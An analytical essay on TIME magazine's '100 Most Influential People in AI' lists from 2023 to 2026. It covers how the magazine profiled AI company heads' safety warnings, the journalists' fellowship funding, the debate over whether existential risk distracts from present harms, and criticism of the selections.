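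In 2024 TIME listed Dario Amodei without his sister, this time as a Shaper. *Dario Amodei* (2024) describes the dangers of AI more fully than any of TIME's other profiles of company heads that year. Amodei worried that people might lose control of AI smarter than they are, and that even before then, terrorists or other non-state groups might use AI to make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. He had helped establish the scaling laws, the finding that neural networks reliably improve with more data and computing power. TIME observed that these laws gave companies the confidence to spend enormous sums on AI, and also make it harder to hold AI back if it proves dangerous.

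Amodei answered that labs can solve these problems only by building and experimenting on the most powerful models. TIME wrote that the argument "may be true, but it's also good for business", and reported that Anthropic expected nearly $850 million in revenue that year. TIME presented the warning, the justification for building anyway and the commercial motive within two paragraphs.

Amodei's case depends on how a careful company affects its rivals. It may make them more careful, but it also adds a competitor, which may speed everyone up. Entering the race makes the world safer only if the first effect is larger. TIME supplied some evidence of the first effect. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of its kind, and OpenAI and DeepMind later adopted similar policies. Anthropic was also the first company to say publicly that it had given the UK AI Safety Institute early access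 to a model.

Anthropic could have done all of this without giving up much. Amodei told TIME that it had tried to make its commitment to safety "a positive, rather than something that hurts us". That is sensible management, but it leaves open what the company would do when safety does hurt it. SB 1047 was a slightly harder test, because it would have bound Anthropic by law. Anthropic first asked for changes, and in August 2024 Amodei wrote to the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. His letter was lukewarm, but friendlier to the bill than OpenAI's position.

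TIME moved Dario Amodei back to the Leaders in 2025, alone, and on the 2026 list the siblings are there together.

### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis was warning about the pace of AI before ChatGPT made the subject popular. In November 2022 he told TIME that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise that they are holding dangerous material (Perrigo, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, 2025). By the autumn of 2023, the year of TIME's first AI list, his emphasis had changed. He told The Guardian that he was obviously "not in the pessimistic camp", or he wouldn't be working on AI, although he had signed the extinction statement five months earlier (*The great debate*, 2023).

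Someone can think a disaster is unlikely and still want governments to treat it as a priority, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. This makes Hassabis's view hard to determine without a probability.

*Demis Hassabis* (Pillay, 2024), a profile for the 2024 list, reports Hassabis's belief that AI will do more good than any earlier technology, provided that people use it well and "build it in the right way". This is the closest the profile comes to a warning, and Pillay took it from a talk hosted by the payments company Stripe. The profile does not explore what building AI the wrong way would look like. Most of it covers DeepMind's achievements, including its protein-folding work, the Gemini language model and a system that reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

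Hassabis also told Pillay that society should discuss how it wants AI to change human relationships, and that DeepMind would try to be "as good a role model as we can be". A few lines earlier, he had said that advanced systems could quickly reach ordinary users through YouTube, Chrome and Android. That was a natural place to ask how DeepMind decides when a system is safe enough to release to so many people, and whether Google's rivalry with OpenAI affects the decision, but the profile covers neither point.

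Hassabis was not among the Leaders on the AI list in 2025. TIME had put him on its general list of influential people that April. Perrigo interviewed him at greater length for that list and asked about his company's conduct and the military use of AI. Google had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons two months earlier.

### Ilya Sutskever

Sutskever helped found OpenAI and was its chief scientist. In 2023 he had just begun co-leading its superalignment team with Jan Leike. TIME's profile that year, *Ilya Sutskever*, opens with the human baby, his favourite precedent for a stronger being protecting a weaker one's interests. Parents care deeply about their children, he told the magazine, so "it can be done". He thought it critical that future systems "feel toward us the way we feel toward our babies", because people won't be able to understand those systems.

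The analogy shows that a powerful mind can care about a helpless one, but not that the helpless one can bring this about, because babies didn't design their parents. Evolution made parents care over a very long time and eliminated many lineages along the way, whereas AI developers may not get many attempts. Sutskever seemed aware of the gap, since he went on to ask, "How does this imprinting work?" The profile presents answering this question as the most important work of a celebrated scientist, but doesn't discuss whether OpenAI's products or its race with Google might interfere with that work.

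According to TIME's 2024 profile of Ilya Sutskever, he voted to remove Sam Altman, reportedly reversed his position under pressure from colleagues, and left OpenAI in May, the same month Jan Leike resigned over its treatment of safety. In June, Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which would stay out of the market to avoid becoming "stuck in a competitive rat race". TIME noted that this implied comparison with OpenAI was the most critical he had been of the company in public.

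In its sharpest remark about any of the company founders, TIME then wrote that Safe Superintelligence was at least the third company, after OpenAI and Anthropic, founded by insiders who believed they could build superintelligent AI more safely than their rivals. TIME added that the race had so far "only accelerated" with each newcomer. This bears directly on Amodei's case for building because it concerns the second of the two effects, the extra speed. But TIME didn't show that the newcomers caused the acceleration, and ChatGPT's success alone would have drawn in a lot of money.

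Safe Superintelligence also stayed only partly out of the market. Investors put $1 billion into the company that same week, and they will presumably want a return. In 2025 one of its co-founders, Daniel Gross, whom TIME had listed as a Leader in 2023, left for Meta's rival effort.

### Musk, Legg and Clark

Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. In August 2024 he publicly supported SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI. TIME listed him as a Leader in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

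The 2023 list also included two founders with lower profiles. Shane Legg, who started DeepMind with Hassabis, had called AI his number one risk for the century as early as 2011, and he signed the extinction statement. Jack Clark of Anthropic told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that the world could not leave the development of AI to private companies alone. Clark's advice would have limited his own company's freedom, which is a reason to take it more seriously than a general statement of concern.

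### Executives who play down the danger

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI and one of the 2023 Leaders, opposed such warnings in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI is code that people write and control, with no goals of its own, so the idea of it deciding to kill humanity is a category error. He compared executives who disagreed to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while sincere Baptists campaigned for it, arguing that strict rules would protect established AI companies from start-ups and free software.

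Andreessen has a financial interest too, since his firm invests in start-ups that such rules would burden. His argument about goals is also weaker than it looks, because an AI system could do harm by pursuing an objective effectively, whether or not it has desires. A chess program has no desires in the human sense, but it still takes its opponent's pieces when that helps it win.

TIME added Mark Zuckerberg to its Leaders category in 2024. That July, in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he had argued that releasing models for anyone to download would make AI safer than keeping them closed, because more people could inspect them. He described catastrophic scenarios for humanity as science fiction. A year later he announced that Meta was pursuing superintelligence. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that the company would have to be careful about what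 it released. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* lists Zuckerberg and the two heads of Meta's new superintelligence lab among the Leaders.

TIME's highest category included both executives who warned about AI's risks and executives who scoffed at such warnings. Giving a warning wasn't required for inclusion, and it doesn't seem to have hurt an executive's chances.

### Did TIME let company heads present themselves as the cautious ones?

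The table compares six profiles from the first two lists.

| Profile | Warning or claim about safety | What TIME set beside it |
|---|---|---|
| The Amodeis, 2023 | Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals | A "diplomatic" account of why they left OpenAI |
| Sutskever, 2023 | Superintelligent AI must care for people as parents do for babies | Nothing on OpenAI's conduct |
| Altman, 2024 | None about catastrophe | Resignations, conflicts of interest, secrecy agreements |
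| Dario Amodei, 2024 | Loss of control, and weapons in the wrong hands | The argument is "good for business" |
| Hassabis, 2024 | AI is beneficial only if built "in the right way" | Nothing on Google's conduct |
| Sutskever, 2024 | Competition is a "rat race" | Each new company has sped up the race |

The charge is fair for Sutskever in 2023 and Hassabis in 2024, because TIME printed their words without testing them. It is partly fair for the Amodeis in 2023. TIME was careful to attribute the claim of greater responsibility to them, but it let them avoid the awkward question of why they had left. The charge is unfair for the other three profiles.

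All three date from 2024, which might suggest that TIME became more sceptical. By then its reporters had a boardroom crisis and a string of resignations to write about, while Google had had nothing comparable. But Perrigo wrote all three, so the scepticism may be as much his as the magazine's. The Hassabis profile, published the same year but by another writer, has none of it.

Even in its critical profiles, TIME doesn't ask what the companies have given up for caution. It pointed out that Amodei's argument suits his business, which gives readers reason to be suspicious. TIME could have told readers more by reporting whether Anthropic had ever delayed a model or turned down revenue for safety, which would help them judge whether his warnings are sincere.

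### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

TIME's fourth list, published in August 2026, again included Altman, Musk and the Amodeis among the Leaders. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). This was a stronger public position than any TIME had quoted in its 2024 profiles, and a considerable change from Altman's 2025 Senate testimony.

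Amodei gave the details in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that requires frontier labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. Governments could block training that looked too dangerous. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would slow AI's acceleration of its own development and give people time to examine each model first. Amodei still opposes a general pause, unlike Yudkowsky and the signatories of the March 2023 letter.

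A law would also remove the standard excuse for not slowing down, which is that a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals. Under a law, all of them would have to wait. The proposal therefore fits Amodei's stated fears better than a voluntary promise would, though supporting a law requires little of a company until the law passes.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. This is Andreessen's bootlegger argument, which fits some parts of the plan better than others. Risk assessments and outside tests burden a small company more than a rich one. The waiting period would mainly delay the company with the strongest model, which will often be Anthropic or OpenAI, and give its competitors time to catch up. Labs in countries without such a law would gain the most.

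## Criticism of the selections

Hardly anyone seems to have argued in print that TIME listed the wrong AI safety researchers and advocates, or too many of them. Commentators have complained instead about the list as a whole, about who pays some of the magazine's writers, and about how much attention existential risk gets in general.

### Conflicts of interest

Marc and Lynne Benioff, who own TIME, have invested in AI start-ups, and so has Salesforce, the software company that Marc Benioff runs. Jacobs disclosed these investments in the letter introducing the first list and wrote that TIME had noted them "where relevant". In June 2024 TIME agreed to license its journalism to OpenAI, and a month later it joined a revenue-sharing scheme run by Perplexity, an AI search company. In its 2024 editor's letter, TIME acknowledged that media companies "like TIME" were forming partnerships with AI firms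 but didn't name its own partners.

These interests give TIME a reason to flatter AI companies, but not to list people who want to restrain them. TIME still ran a critical profile of Sam Altman ten weeks after the OpenAI deal.

Money from funders of AI safety could have the opposite effect. The Tarbell Fellowship pays early-career journalists to cover AI at established newsrooms. It advertised its 2024 places on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and often treats AI as a leading danger. In the advertisement, the fellowship argued that people who want to reduce the risks of AI neglect journalism as a career, and promised reporters who could "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI". Three of the first seven fellows were at TIME. Open Philanthropy, the foundation led by Cari Tuna, recommended a $575,000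 grant to support the programme as part of its work to build a community focused on global catastrophic risks.

OpenAI has objected to the arrangement, though not to TIME's list. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that the company complained privately to NBC News that a Tarbell fellow had written a story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits. One of those nonprofits, Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, helps fund Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure. Tani counts four Tarbell fellows at TIME over several years.

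TIME's disclosures of its reporters' fellowships are uneven. It disclosed Harry Booth and Tharin Pillay's Tarbell Fellowship on its 2024 roster. Pillay's TIME author page also mentions the fellowship's support, but Booth's describes him only as a reporter in the London bureau, which may just mean that his fellowship has ended. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which runs the programme, lists Booth among its placements.

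The position in 2023 is less clear. Jacobs's letter covers the Benioffs' investments but doesn't mention the fellows. TIME's *Will Henshall* calls Henshall, one of the magazine's AI writers that year, an "editorial fellow" but names no funder, so readers can't tell whether Henshall was one of the three fellows. TIME could easily have been more open, as it was in May 2023, when TIME (2023) announced a fellowship in nuclear security reporting in a press release that named both the reporter and the foundation behind it.

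The potential conflict extends to Booth's 2024 profile of Jan Leike, who had just joined Anthropic. According to TIME's *Cari Tuna* (2024), the philanthropic work of Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, included a 2021 investment in that company. The Tuna profile doesn't mention the fellowship either, so anyone who reached it from a search engine would miss the disclosure on the roster.

Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that Tarbell keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and what fellows write, and that it never directs coverage. But funders can still influence coverage by choosing which young reporters to support, so the articles themselves are better evidence of independence than Crosson's assurance.

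The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics in articles by the 2025 fellows. But many of its examples concern deepfakes, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, alleged bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres. AI ethics researchers worry about these at least as much as safety researchers do. The Examiner also did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who may write about the same things.

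Among the list profiles, Pillay's uncritical 2024 piece on Demis Hassabis is hard to square with a fellowship that slants its writers towards alarm.

Naina Bajekal, who led the work on the first list, later became director of communications at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). She told Tani that the organisation is not involved in coverage decisions. Her later job is weak evidence about choices made in 2023, and two other editors, Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed, led the 2024 selection that included Tuna.

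### Whether existential risk crowds out present harms

Several AI ethics researchers made this complaint months before TIME listed them. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, with co-author Angelina McMillan-Major, published a reply to that month's pause letter, arguing that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. In August Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in Scientific American.

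The editors of Nature agreed with these critics. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on public discussion of risk, quotes the editors' view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". TIME's own profile of Tuna notes that Open Philanthropy had drawn scrutiny for favouring extreme dangers over current ones such as bias. Tuna replied that "today's AI biases foreshadow tomorrow's critical risks", which treats the two as parts of one problem. That may be true of research into how models work, but it doesn't help someone who has already been denied a loan because of a biased system.

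None of these critics was writing about the TIME100 AI, and the list provides little evidence for their view. In 2023 it included eight AI ethics researchers and ten people clearly associated with AI safety. None of the eight returned in 2024, but the new list included Sasha Luccioni, who works on AI's effect on the climate, and Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old campaigner against sexualised deepfakes.

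The complaint also includes a prediction about readers, which two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each participant saw one set of five headlines with their opening lines, or none. One set presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another covered immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third covered benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they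 would matter.

If existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should rate these harms lower than those who read nothing. The table shows the difference between the two groups, with the p-value in brackets, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat p-values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
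|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven differences are positive, the opposite of what the complaint predicts, although only one is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, narrowly misses significance, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, but participants still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

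*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, took the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It added that Hoes had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" on social media, so any bias on her part would have favoured the critics. The point about bias is fair, but the conclusion goes too far, because the experiments measured what people said straight after reading five headlines. Months of alarming coverage might affect them differently.

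The experiments also can't settle whether existential risk draws money, newspaper space or legislators' time away from problems such as bias. Readers can worry about both at once, but a foundation has to divide a limited budget between them. TIME's list also has a fixed number of places, but safety figures took only ten or eleven of the hundred in each of the first two years. TIME could have added more ethics researchers by leaving out a few executives.

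### Celebrities and missing chipmakers

In 2024 TIME listed the actors Scarlett Johansson and Anil Kapoor but left out Elon Musk. In 2026 it included Ben Affleck and Paris Hilton but left out Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, who run the two dominant makers of AI processors. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* called their absence inexplicable. Huang had been on all three earlier lists, and Nvidia had just reported some of the largest quarterly earnings in American corporate history. Nvidia's only representative on the 2026 list was Josh Parker, its head of sustainability.

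Including the celebrities is easier to defend than the omissions. Johansson has achieved more than most critics of OpenAI, which withdrew a ChatGPT voice after she complained in May 2024 that it sounded like hers. Kapoor had won a court order in Delhi against the misuse of his voice and image, including by AI. According to The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026), a Reuters report, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt was listed as a co-founder of a group that campaigns for creators' rights over AI.

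Tom's Hardware also called Senator Bernie Sanders a surprising choice, but senators can vote on AI laws. Sanders is relevant to AI safety because he told TIME that "we have to stop the development of superintelligence".

The State of AI (2026), a commentary site, makes a better version of the objection by contrasting Hilton with Liang Mong Song, co-head of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Liang's decisions limit which chips China can make, while Hilton's influence comes from the size of her audience. TIME calls both influential, which hides the difference. The safety figures' listings are ambiguous in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky changed what people talk about and Elizabeth Kelly ran an institute that tested models, but their listings don't show which kind of influence counts for more.

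Huang's omission shows even more clearly than Hinton's in 2024 that an absence from the list can mean little, since nobody thinks Huang lost his influence over AI between 2025 and 2026. The absences of Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks may also mean little.

A researcher's absence from a later list is only weak evidence that they have lost influence. Of the 100 people on the 2023 list, 91 were missing a year later. A rough calculation based on that figure assumes that a previously listed researcher is equally likely to have kept or lost their influence, and that TIME leaves out 90% of those who kept it and all of those who lost it. The chance that a missing researcher has lost influence is then 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%, compared with 50% before checking the list.

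People whom TIME has never listed are harder to judge. The State of AI points out that fame tends to come well after the work that earns it, and that a process that starts by asking prominent people for names will favour people they already know. This would disadvantage technical safety researchers who publish little outside their field.

### The list as publicity

The State of AI reported that the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT and the image library Shutterstock had press releases about their own people ready on the morning the 2026 list came out. The site says the list has "a second job", filling the rooms at TIME's events. Deloitte was the main sponsor that year, with Booking.com and Cognizant as partners. Executives from all three were due to speak at a TIME dinner in San Francisco in September, alongside people on the list such as Gordon-Levitt. TIME had already held AI events that year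 in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco.

The State of AI found no sign that sponsors influence who gets listed, and it praised the 17 journalists' reporting. One profile revealed that Mark Zuckerberg had called Yann LeCun on a Sunday to try to talk him out of leaving Meta. If selling dinners around the list affects the choices at all, it probably favours executives and actors, since consulting firms have more reason to pay to meet them than to meet alignment researchers.

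Safety organisations also used the listings as publicity, though mostly with restraint. CAIS's *TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023), on the press page of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, consists of a title, a date and a link. CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, waited 11 days and then posted passages from TIME's profiles of Russell and of Hendrycks, a Berkeley graduate. The first was about Russell feeling more optimistic than a decade earlier, and the second covered Hendrycks's daily work but left out his prediction about an arms race.

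NIST announced Kelly's listing a day after the 2024 list came out. It wrote that TIME had "recognized" her leadership and policy work, but it didn't mention any danger from AI. All three organisations used the listing to show that their people were important, not to warn about AI.

Supporters of the AI ethics researchers also publicized the listings. In *Technology and Society Grantees Included in TIME Magazine’s 100 Most Influential People*, Perkins (2023) announced the listings of Joy Buolamwini and Gebru for the Heising-Simons Foundation, which funds their work. The MIT Media Lab celebrated Buolamwini, a former student, in *Dr. Joy Buolamwini named to TIME's Most Influential People in AI 2023*. The publicity therefore helped both sides of the argument over existential risk.

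The TIME100 AI list seems to have drawn little attention on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. Opponents of the AI safety movement haven't said much about it either. The Washington Examiner attacked the funding of journalists and named TIME as one of the newsrooms that took fellows from the Tarbell Fellowship, but it did not criticize the list.
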